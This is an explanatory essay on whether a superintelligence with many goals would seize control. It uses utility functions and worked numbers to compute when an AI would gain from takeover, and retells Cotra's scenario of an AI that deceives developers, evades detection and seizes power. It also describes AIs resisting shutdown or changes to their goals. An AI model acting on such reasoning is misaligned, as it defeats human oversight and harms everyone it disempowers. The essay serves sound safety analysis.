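# Would a superintelligence with many interests take extreme actions?

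## The dispute over single-minded and many-sided AI

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and strategy. For more than twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether such a system would try to take over, meaning gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Takeover is one kind of extreme action. An action is extreme if it seizes resources or control on a scale that would disempower humanity, or does harm on that scale as a means to something else.

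Many of the best-known arguments for expecting extreme actions involve a single-minded agent, which pursues one narrow final goal and gives no weight to anything else. A machine that wants only paperclips, for example, has no reason to spare a city whose steel would make more of them. People are not like that, and critics doubt that a highly capable AI would be. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that very few people seek control over the whole world. Fear of failure is only part of the reason, he writes, because most people find the prospect "rather unappealing". On this view, an agent with varied interests would have little use for world domination and would lose too much by pursuing it.

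Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also assume an AI with varied interests but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the book's companion site, they argue that an agent with many wants will go after nearly everything if just one of those wants can never be fully satisfied.

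### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, which uses "terminal" to mean final, gives the example that people want fun and good food for their own sake but make plastic only because it is useful. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that hardly anyone feels a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with very different lives all do it because failing to would get in the way of most other things they care about. When the agent is a piece of software, "wants" means only that the system picks actions that tend to bring the thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

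Bostrom's paper also sets out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill can serve very different goals, as when a gifted accountant works for a hospital or for a fraud ring. So one cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it will be kind, or that counting grains of sand will bore it. The thesis concerns what is possible. It does not predict which goals real training will produce, and it allows for agents with many goals as much as agents with one.

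Goals also differ in whether they are satiable, meaning that past some point more resources no longer serve them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but will not be stockpiling canisters an hour later. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the example of hunger. It notes that wanting to eat is compatible with being a good person, but that almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A satiable goal can therefore still lead to harm. A goal is insatiable if more resources always serve it at least a little, and the usual example is the wish to make the world better. For most people, the desire for wealth falls somewhere between the two.

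The remaining terms come from decision theory. Suppose a tenant scores every flat out of ten for rent, daylight and the walk to work. The scoring rule is a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose the tenant can apply for only one flat, with a 50% chance of getting one that scores 10 or a 90% chance of getting one that scores 6. Counting no flat as zero, the expected utilities are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so a maximiser applies for the flat that scores 6. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard, such as the first flat it finds that scores at least 5. A side constraint is a limit on how an agent may pursue its goals, which it does not trade away for better results. A tenant who would not forge a payslip for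 any flat has one. *Where I'm at with AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attaches another to its author's goals: "don't murder anyone to achieve this, obviously?!"

The tenant has one utility function and three concerns. Much of the debate goes wrong at exactly this point, by sliding from "it maximises one utility function" to "it has one goal". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who did a good deal to bring utility functions into the subject, introduced them with an agent that has two goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, describes a chess robot whose makers would also like it to play checkers, and which therefore needs some way to weigh one game against the other. The case for using a single function is consistency. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles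 and burn fuel for nothing, and a single numerical score for every outcome rules that out. It puts no limit on how many things go into the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into *n* regions, give the agent a separate utility function for the state *s* of each region, and add them up:

U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

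The parts can be as many and as unlike one another as one pleases.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent with many terms in its utility function will behave in a many-sided way. Suppose Omohundro's robot has ten hours, plays one game an hour, and gets three points for each game of chess and two for each game of checkers. It will play only chess, because each game of checkers would earn it one point less. If each further game of the same kind instead counts for less, so that *c* games of chess and *k* games of checkers are worth 3√c + 2√k, the best split is seven games of chess and three of checkers. The robot has the same two goals in both cases and ranks chess higher in both, so the difference in behavior comes from the shape of the utility function.

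In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected to the picture of an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, is about this essay. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum post about the essay, replied that a mathematically complex utility function may still produce monomaniacal behaviour. The commenter is right that this can happen, but whether it would happen depends on the function.

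### Where the single-minded picture came from

The earliest of the stock examples is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credit him with the speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an Alignment Forum entry on the scenario, names Minsky only as its possible source. The AI's goal is satiable in principle, since a proof would achieve it. The danger lies in what the AI might destroy to find a proof, because it has no other goals that the destruction would set back.

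Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a goal with no stopping point. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into facilities for making them. The bland goal is useful because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains, paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

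In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom also recommended giving a superintelligence a single top goal. He argued that an agent with a clearly identified top goal will not rationally change it, since changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He allowed that this might not hold for humans, who have competing drives and ideals and perhaps no top goal. For a machine, he thought it was a good reason to build in an explicit top goal of friendliness, which could then be relied on to last. Single-mindedness was thus partly a design proposal. The paperclip machine illustrates what happens when well-meaning programmers get the goal wrong in that design, so it was never evidence that capable systems tend to end up with one goal.

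In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk, he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off because it could not play chess while off. It would protect its utility function because a change would turn its future efforts to something other than chess. It would also acquire more computers and energy because they would help it play. It would end up behaving, in Omohundro's words, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

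He claimed that the reasoning about resources holds for almost all goals, and it is hard to deny that resources help. But he added that a system has no particular prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. This is a separate assumption, and the conclusion depends on it just as much. A robot that loved chess and also cared about people would have the same use for the computers, but it would have a reason not to steal them.

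In a 2012 paper, Bostrom turned the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, which people have argued over since. It claims that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. He wrote that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

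Bostrom's illustrations stayed narrow. In one footnote, he reduces the goal to making just 32 paperclips and argues that an expected-utility maximiser could still go on acquiring resources without limit to keep checking that it had made 32. He adds that acquiring the extra resources must have no relevant downside for the agent, and that no other action may offer higher expected utility. An agent with nothing else to do easily meets the second condition. An agent with other interests might have something better to do than recount its paperclips, though that alternative may or may not be safer for people.

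More recent defenders no longer assume a single goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to drivers, who nearly all need fuel wherever they are going. They describe a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which is best served by today's humans being happy, alive and free. On this account too, a good part of the danger comes from goals that leave out human welfare.

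The thesis had doubters from early on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, and Tipler, who argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Unlike Thorstad's objection, neither of these depends on how many goals the agent has.

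### Three claims about power

Bostrom's definition, Thorstad argues, contains an inference from one claim to another, and the case for catastrophe needs a claim stronger than either.

Goal Realization is the claim that several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, across a wide range of goals and situations. Power and money are the obvious candidates. The claim is only about usefulness, and Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formulated the idea for power in decision-theoretic terms and found "at least an element of truth" in it, but warned that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney concludes that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute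 power. A superintelligence might be such an agent, so this qualification supports the critics less than it first seems to.

Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values. This shifts the subject from goals to agents, which have several goals at once. Thorstad says that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He will sometimes bend these principles, but he would not abandon them "even for great instrumental gain".

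Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to draw his salary every month, but this is far less extreme than robbing a bank, which is far less extreme than seeking total control over everyone else. Showing that power is useful, or even that agents generally tend to seek some of it, is not enough to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

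That seems logically right, but the bank example shows less than it may appear to. Thorstad would stay out of the vault because he cares about other people and the law. Someone who loved opera, sailing and old wine but cared about nobody else would have varied interests and no such scruple. "Varied interests" can mean many wants, or it can mean wants that count against harming people, and the critic's case needs the second kind. The orthogonality thesis gives no assurance that an AI would have them. Thorstad is hopeful because language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave the right reasons. This is evidence that the model can state the objection, but much weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it could gain real power.

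Not every flaw in an AI's values leads to catastrophe. In Thorstad's example, a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. He describes two much stronger kinds of misalignment that might support the fear of takeover. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. The single-minded agent is the limiting case, because it gives disempowerment a weight of zero. In rapid swamping, the agent may count disempowerment as bad, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the badness. Suppose an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each galaxy it can turn to its favourite purpose as a gain of 1. It would disempower humanity to gain two thousand galaxies, but not to gain a hundred.

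The number of goals an agent has does not settle the dispute, because an agent with any number of interests can still take extreme actions, and an agent with a single interest can be harmless if that interest takes few resources to satisfy and it is easy to check that it has been satisfied. The open question is what, if anything, would lead an agent with many goals from Goal Realization to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

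## What happens when many goals are added together

Yudkowsky and Soares's case that varied goals make an AI more dangerous starts with the claim that one insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable. Their example in *Can the AI be satisfied* is a person who needs only so much oxygen but also wants to make the world better. Similarly, an AI with 999 goals that can be satisfied and one that cannot would prefer to spend "all of the universe's remaining resources" on the last one.

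As a claim about preferences, this is correct. When an agent's total utility *U* is the sum of its utilities for *n* separate goals, the benefit of a little more of some resource *R* is the sum of the benefits to each goal:

dU/dR = dU₁/dR + dU₂/dR + … + dUₙ/dR

Extra resources add no value for a goal that is already fully satisfied. But if they never set back any goal, they increase the total value as long as they advance at least one.

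Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier and more complicated an agent's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. If each goal had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, an agent with ten goals would have a 40% chance of having at least one insatiable goal, and an agent with a hundred would have a 99.4% chance. But if each goal also had a 5% chance of making the agent unwilling to disempower people, the agent with a hundred goals would almost certainly have one of those too. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the second 5% far lower, because they think nearly any goal can be insatiable and very few protect people.

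A preference for more resources is also not yet a plan to seize them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) works out how much follows from having more options. Take the set of plans Π₁ open to an agent, and a larger set Π₂ that contains all of them. If the old plans keep their value and cost no more than before, then

sup{V(π) : π ∈ Π₂} ≥ sup{V(π) : π ∈ Π₁}

where V(π) is the expected value of a plan and "sup" is the highest value that the plans in the set reach or approach. So free options never hurt. But the two sides can be equal, and in practice acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response. Those costs belong in the calculation, and so does anything the agent dislikes about the means.

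### Ten goals and one Sun

Suppose an AI has ten goals. A single one-gigawatt power plant supplies all the energy it can use for nine of them, and each of the nine is worth 10 points when fully met, so the AI starts with 90 points. Every additional plant would further advance the tenth goal. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ times the plant's, and the AI could capture all of it, but only by disempowering humanity, which it counts as a loss of 50 points. (Assume for now that the attempt cannot fail, and that the AI cannot take the Sun and spare the Earth.)

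Whether it goes ahead depends on how the value of the tenth goal grows with the number of plants, *x*:

| Value of the tenth goal | Gain from the Sun | Net result with a 50-point aversion | Net result with no aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × (1 − 1/*x*) | just under 10 | about −40 | about +10 |
| log₁₀ *x* | 17.6 | −32.4 | +17.6 |
| *x* ÷ 10¹² | 380,000 | +379,950 | +380,000 |

All three versions of the tenth goal are insatiable, because another plant always adds some value. Yet an expected-utility maximiser with the 50-point aversion leaves the Sun alone under the first two versions and seizes it under the third.

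With the logarithmic goal, each tenfold increase in power adds one point, so a hundred billion suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, would bring the gain to only 28.6 points. To outweigh its 50-point aversion, the AI would need 10⁵⁰ plants, or about 3 × 10³² suns, far more than the number of stars in the observable universe. This AI always wants more power, but no amount within reach would make it disempower anyone. The AI with the linear goal breaks even at 5 × 10¹³ plants, about one part in 7,600 of the Sun's output. If each plant were worth much less, the AI would need more of them, but with linear growth some amount is always enough. At 10⁻¹⁶ points a plant, the Sun would be worth only 38 points, but two suns would be worth 76.

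The goal in the first row can always gain more value, but it can never be worth more than 10 points. Economists use a family of curves that includes both this goal's curve and the logarithm. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner values humanity's consumption by a formula with one parameter, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the logarithm is the case where θ is 1. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). The first row of the table is the case where θ is 2, multiplied by ten. According to the paper, most estimates of θ for individual people are above 1, but estimates about people's spending give no reason to expect the same of an AI.

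If the three AIs have no aversion, they all take the Sun whatever the shape of the curve, even for a gain of a millionth of a point. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of agent in mind when they write that an AI "would need to have a reason to let us use resources". Their conclusion therefore needs two premises, that the AI has an insatiable goal and that the counterweight to it is missing or too weak, and the addition argument supplies only the first.

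Their argument does not rest entirely on addition. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page on their site, describes the reasoning about sums as a simplification of a claim about how planning works. They think that a system which pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one which pushes a little and then stops. This is why *Can we just make it lazy?* says that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." If they are right, we could not rely on an AI with the nine satiable goals to settle for less than it could get. But this does not apply to the AIs in the first two rows of the table, because each pursues the highest total score it can reach, and leaving people in control is part of how it gets that score.

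### Making sure and standing guard

A goal that looks satiable may still absorb resources. An AI that can never be certain it has met a goal could always use more resources to raise the probability that it has. It might also want to defend what it has permanently, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it building up defences against distant aliens who might arrive in millions of years. They argue that even an AI that cared only about painting one particular car red could use more energy to make extra sure that the car was red and that nobody could ever paint it blue.

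Suppose the AI is already 99.9999% certain that it has met one of its nine satiable goals, which is worth 10 points. Removing the remaining one-in-a-million doubt would add 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 points. The 50-point aversion is five million times larger, so the goal would have to be worth more than 50 million points to outweigh it. An AI without the aversion would take the Sun to gain 0.00001 points, provided that the project had no other drawbacks that outweighed the gain. Bostrom attached the same condition to the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

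Defence can be worth much more, because it may protect something that lasts. Suppose the red car earns 10 points for every year it stays red, and the AI gives distant years as much weight as near ones. A billion years of red car are then worth 10 billion points, and removing a one-in-a-million risk of losing them is worth 10,000 points, enough to outweigh the aversion. If the AI instead discounted each successive year by 1%, the car's whole future would be worth about 1,000 points and the extra protection 0.001 points. The result also depends on whether the aversion applies every year. An AI that lost 50 points for each year humanity stayed disempowered would leave the Sun alone with or without discounting.

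People are a nearer threat than aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI with everything it wants might regard humans as dangerous, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Suppose the AI would lose all 90 of its points to such a rival. If it puts the chance of a rival at 10%, disempowering humanity saves it 9 points on average, which is too few to outweigh the aversion. If it puts the chance at 60%, it saves 54 points, which is enough. The AI would then take over to keep its one power plant, even though it has no insatiable goal and needs nothing more. That seems a more serious worry than endless checking, since the chance of a rival might not be tiny.

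Redwood Research's proposal to meet an AI's wants that take few resources to satisfy addresses a related motive. An AI that can get its power plant by cooperating has less reason to lie or steal for it. The proposal does nothing about a tenth goal that keeps growing, and Redwood concedes that it could backfire, just as people who fundamentally oppose a regime have more time and energy to organise a rebellion once they no longer struggle for food.

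A goal can also be satiable and still require enormous resources, such as an entire galaxy. Even an AI that needed only a few solar systems would begin its work on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the most straightforward way to proceed would be to extract the planet's resources until nobody could live there. They acknowledge that the AI could reach its goals without killing anyone, but say it would not necessarily bother if it did not care about humanity at all.

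### When the counterweight fails

The comparison in the ten-goal example can come out badly in two ways, which correspond to Thorstad's two kinds of severe misalignment. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI's aversion is too weak. If training left the AI with an aversion of 5 points where its designers wanted 50, the AI with the logarithmic goal would seize the Sun for its 17.6 points. In rapid swamping, which is the linear case, the aversion is at full strength but an achievable amount of the tenth goal is worth more.

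Swamping depends on what an agent can achieve as well as on what it values. Until the linear AI can obtain about 5 × 10¹³ plants, it behaves almost exactly as if it had no tenth goal, since a thousand plants are worth only a billionth of a point to it. It could go from harmless to dangerous by becoming more capable, without any change in its values, and its earlier behavior would give almost no warning.

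Thorstad doubts that training would produce either failure, but he considers two ways it might. The first is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward a stand-in for what they want. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to turn the red brick on end and let go. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which goals that worked well in training work badly in new situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys for their own sake and, where keys were plentiful, ignored the chests.

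He grants that reward mis-specification and goal misgeneralisation will both happen to some degree. But he thinks dramatic mis-specification is mainly a danger for systems whose makers have to write the goal as a simple formula, and that a system able to understand instructions and morality does not need such a formula. He argues that misgeneralisation becomes rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as it does in people. He thinks "no extant example of goal misgeneralization comes close" to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

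Putting a bucket on a head is indeed far less extreme than taking over the world. But the argument from broad training is weaker against swamping than against underweighting. No training environment offers an AI 5 × 10¹³ power plants, so none could correct a goal whose effects appear only at that scale. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that humane behaviour in training is poor evidence of how an AI would behave with vastly more options. However, no training environment would reward such a goal either, so anyone who predicts swamping needs to explain where the goal would come from. The tomato and key examples do not settle whether swamping would happen.

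Tarsney considers what to expect if we know nothing about an AI's basic preferences. No goal is certain to lead an agent to seize power, because a strong enough aversion to power-seeking could prevent it. But given this ignorance, he suggests, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. He also notes that a 50/50 chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad has to answer that we are not ignorant, because developers choose the training and people wrote most of the training text. That surely makes an aversion more likely, though it does not show how strong the aversion would be.

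How strong the aversion needs to be depends on the AI's goal. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states, and they think an AI might do the same. In the ten-goal example, a modest aversion of 20 points would stop the AI with the logarithmic goal but not the one with the linear goal.

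Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on a modest weight for a different reason, which is that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might edit people to suit its other preferences, or decide that all life forms count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

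Most of these stories are about what an AI would do with people once it was in charge. An AI with an aversion to taking charge would not need the right theory of what is good for people, because it would leave them in control. It would still need to recognise disempowerment that came gradually, or that people had agreed to because they believed something false. This is hard to specify, but it requires much less than a full account of human flourishing.

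Developers could also try to build in a counterweight that no gain on other goals could outweigh. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends something of this kind for building a useful agent that also lets people shut it down. An additive utility function gives every consideration a weight, and the agent may fail to learn the right weights from the preferences in its training data. A lexicographic utility function instead puts considerations in layers. The agent compares its options on the first layer and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With the disempowerment of humanity in the first layer and the ten goals in the second, a gain of 380,000 points could not justify disempowering humanity. This is one way to write a side constraint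 as mathematics, but if the first layer is the probability of disempowering humanity, the AI would abandon all ten goals to reduce that probability from two in a trillion to one in a trillion.

### Lists that leave something out

An AI with a long list of goals can also lack a counterweight if the list leaves something out. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a builder asked for the largest and cheapest house possible will make the insulation as thin as the law allows, because money spent on insulation can't be spent on floor space.

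Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a very long list of goals because it shares every human value except the preference for novelty. It therefore steers towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. They do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could probably also keep the AI from acting before they had finished.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern holds in a formal model. In the model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot does all the work, and its objective, the proxy, covers only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Every attribute uses up some of a limited stock of resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the value of its proxy for as long as it can.

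Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy that the system maximizes includes only those two. As an illustration, suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility first rises, reaching 20 with 5 units of everything. The system continues because the proxy can still rise. It stops with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of diversity or well-being, which leaves utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

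The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the state would not be final.

Being at the floor is not necessarily a disaster. In the example, the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The second theorem identifies when the loss has no such limit. The condition is that, for any level of human utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of human utility, however low, the robot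 will push human utility to that level or below, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If the condition does not hold, the robot can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit without doing this.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition, since each further unit of an attribute then does people less good for the resources it takes. Diminishing returns therefore have opposite effects in the AI's utility and in people's. They limit what the AI stands to gain from a takeover, but they also make a world with a vast amount of a few good things and very little of the rest bad for people.

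The theorems assume that the robot gives the missing attributes no weight, that all attributes compete for the same resources, and that the robot optimises fully. They also assume that the proxy rises with every attribute on the list, which makes every listed goal insatiable. But the proof of the first theorem uses only one such attribute, the one that receives the freed resources, so it would also hold for a robot with nine satiated goals and one insatiable one. Under the other assumptions, a single insatiable goal is enough to drive an attribute missing from the list to its minimum.

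The theorems no longer apply if an AI gives the omitted goals even a small weight, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes diversity and well-being at a tenth of their proper weight. The recommender now stops with about 7 units each of revenue and engagement and 0.7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 15.5, which is still below the 16 it started from.

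Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that several remedies work within the model, with the added assumption that the utility function and the resource constraint are both smooth and suitably curved. If the proxy is suitably chosen and the robot keeps every attribute missing from it constant, any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. But this requires the robot to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can watch the robot and, at regular intervals, change its proxy or switch it off. If the robot might destroy any amount of something valuable for a tiny gain, the human gets the best guarantee by switching it off at once.

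The outlook is better if the robot lowers an unlisted attribute only to free resources for a listed one. The human should then list whatever currently does people the most good for the resources it takes. At the start of the recommender example that is revenue and engagement, as the designers chose. Their proxy goes wrong only because nobody replaces it once all four attributes are at 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power as a safeguard. Changing the proxy often guarantees steady improvement as long as some attributes are more worth raising than others. If the robot also holds everything unlisted constant, and the human always lists the attributes for which further resources would do people the most and the least good, the process converges on the best state for people.

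These updates work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state both requirements, and the robot in their model meets the second because they built it that way. A superintelligence might not meet it. If Bostrom is right that keeping one's final goals unchanged serves almost any final goal, a superintelligence would have a reason to stop people from changing its proxy.

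## When seizing control would be worth the risk to the agent

In the ten-goal example, the AI was certain to succeed in seizing the Sun. A real attempt could fail, and the AI might then lose everything it had. So even an AI that had no scruples and always wanted more power plants might leave people in charge if it was already getting enough of what it wanted and had a poor chance of seizing control.

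In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, set out what would have to be true of an AI for it to seek power its developers never meant it to have. He thinks discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, too often stop after showing that power would serve some part of an AI's motives, when they should consider all its motives together and all its options. He groups the conditions into those about the AI's agency, its motivation and its incentives.

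### Wants that power could serve

The agency conditions are that the AI can make plans and choose between them, that this planning drives its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that the plans it considers include seizing power. Carlsmith expects AI companies to deliberately build systems that meet most of these conditions, because an AI has to plan and follow through to run a business or finish a week-long coding project.

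The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI that wants as few lies as possible to be told anywhere could use vast computing power to monitor every conversation on Earth, while an AI that only wants never to lie itself would have no use for that power. Developers could easily aim for one of these goals and get the other. Carlsmith's own example is an AI that learns to be harmless, but understands this as minimising harm even in the distant future.

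Time limits matter because power takes time to acquire. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might do better with a lot of extra computing power, but unless it is very fast, it might not have time to hack into anyone's servers. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, though customers will want help with five-year business plans and retirement savings.

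Building an AI with a very short horizon may be harder than it sounds. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk about joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI like a drug-addicted rat that never thinks beyond the next press of the lever. It would never plan an escape, because an escape takes several seconds. But if its makers measured time by a clock, it might hack the clock, and if they gave it a more robust notion of time, it might spend all its effort trying to invent a time machine.

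An AI that wants a high score on today's task has less to gain from seizing control than one that wants to shape what the galaxy looks like in a million years. The score is local, arrives today, and can't rise above its maximum. Developers can also grant it easily. The galaxy-shaping AI could use every star it can reach, its work is never finished, and no developer can give it what it wants. Redwood Research warns that the two kinds of goal can sound alike. For example, reward is easy to provide unless the AI specifically wants rewards that will give it long-term power.

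Even an AI whose wants are easy to satisfy might try to take over if its developers kept refusing to satisfy them. Redwood retells a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex wants reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get more of it. The developers penalise the deceptions they catch, which teaches Alex to avoid the kinds they can detect. The developers then see less and less misbehaviour and carry on. Alex eventually seizes control because it has become confident that doing so will work and secure its rewards. Whether an AI with such a modest goal would go this far depends on its other options for achieving it, which are the subject of the third group of conditions.

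### The break-even chance of success

Carlsmith illustrates the incentive conditions with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to flee the country and live under a false name. Her decision depends on what he calls satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants $10 million on those terms), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how badly she wants to avoid getting caught). An AI considering a takeover would have its own version of each.

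Leave inhibition aside for a moment. Write *U*(cooperate), *U*(takeover) and *U*(fail) for the utility of each outcome, and *p* for the AI's estimate of its chance of success. An expected-utility maximiser attempts a takeover if

*p* × *U*(takeover) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(fail) > *U*(cooperate)

Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of success:

*p*\* = (*U*(cooperate) − *U*(fail)) ÷ (*U*(takeover) − *U*(fail))

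The AI tries to seize control when its chance of success is above the threshold *p*\* and cooperates when it is below. If cooperating is no better for the AI than failing, *p*\* is zero and any chance of success is worth taking.

Suppose an AI controls a millionth of all resources as long as it cooperates. A successful takeover would give it everything, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If its utility equals its share of resources, *r*, then it would attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success exceeded *p*\*, which is one in a million.

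Now suppose the AI's utility is *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *r* is its share and *k* is some small constant share. Utility rises with *r* but never reaches 1, and it is one half when *r* equals *k*. If the AI holds a millionth and *k* is also a millionth, it already has about half the maximum utility, so it needs about a 50% chance of success for seizing control to be worth the risk. If *k* is a hundred-millionth, the AI already has about 99% of the maximum, so it needs about a 99% chance.

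| Utility of a share *r* | Break-even chance | Gain from an attempt with a 99.9% chance | The same, with an aversion worth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | one in a million | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| *r*/(*r* + 10⁻⁶) | about 50% | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| *r*/(*r* + 10⁻⁸) | about 99% | 0.0089 | −0.0011 |

All three AIs always want more resources, and they have scruples about taking them only in the last column. So although an insatiable goal is enough to make an AI prefer more resources to fewer, we can infer very little from it about the odds at which the AI would gamble. But all three would seize control if the chance of success were 99.9%.

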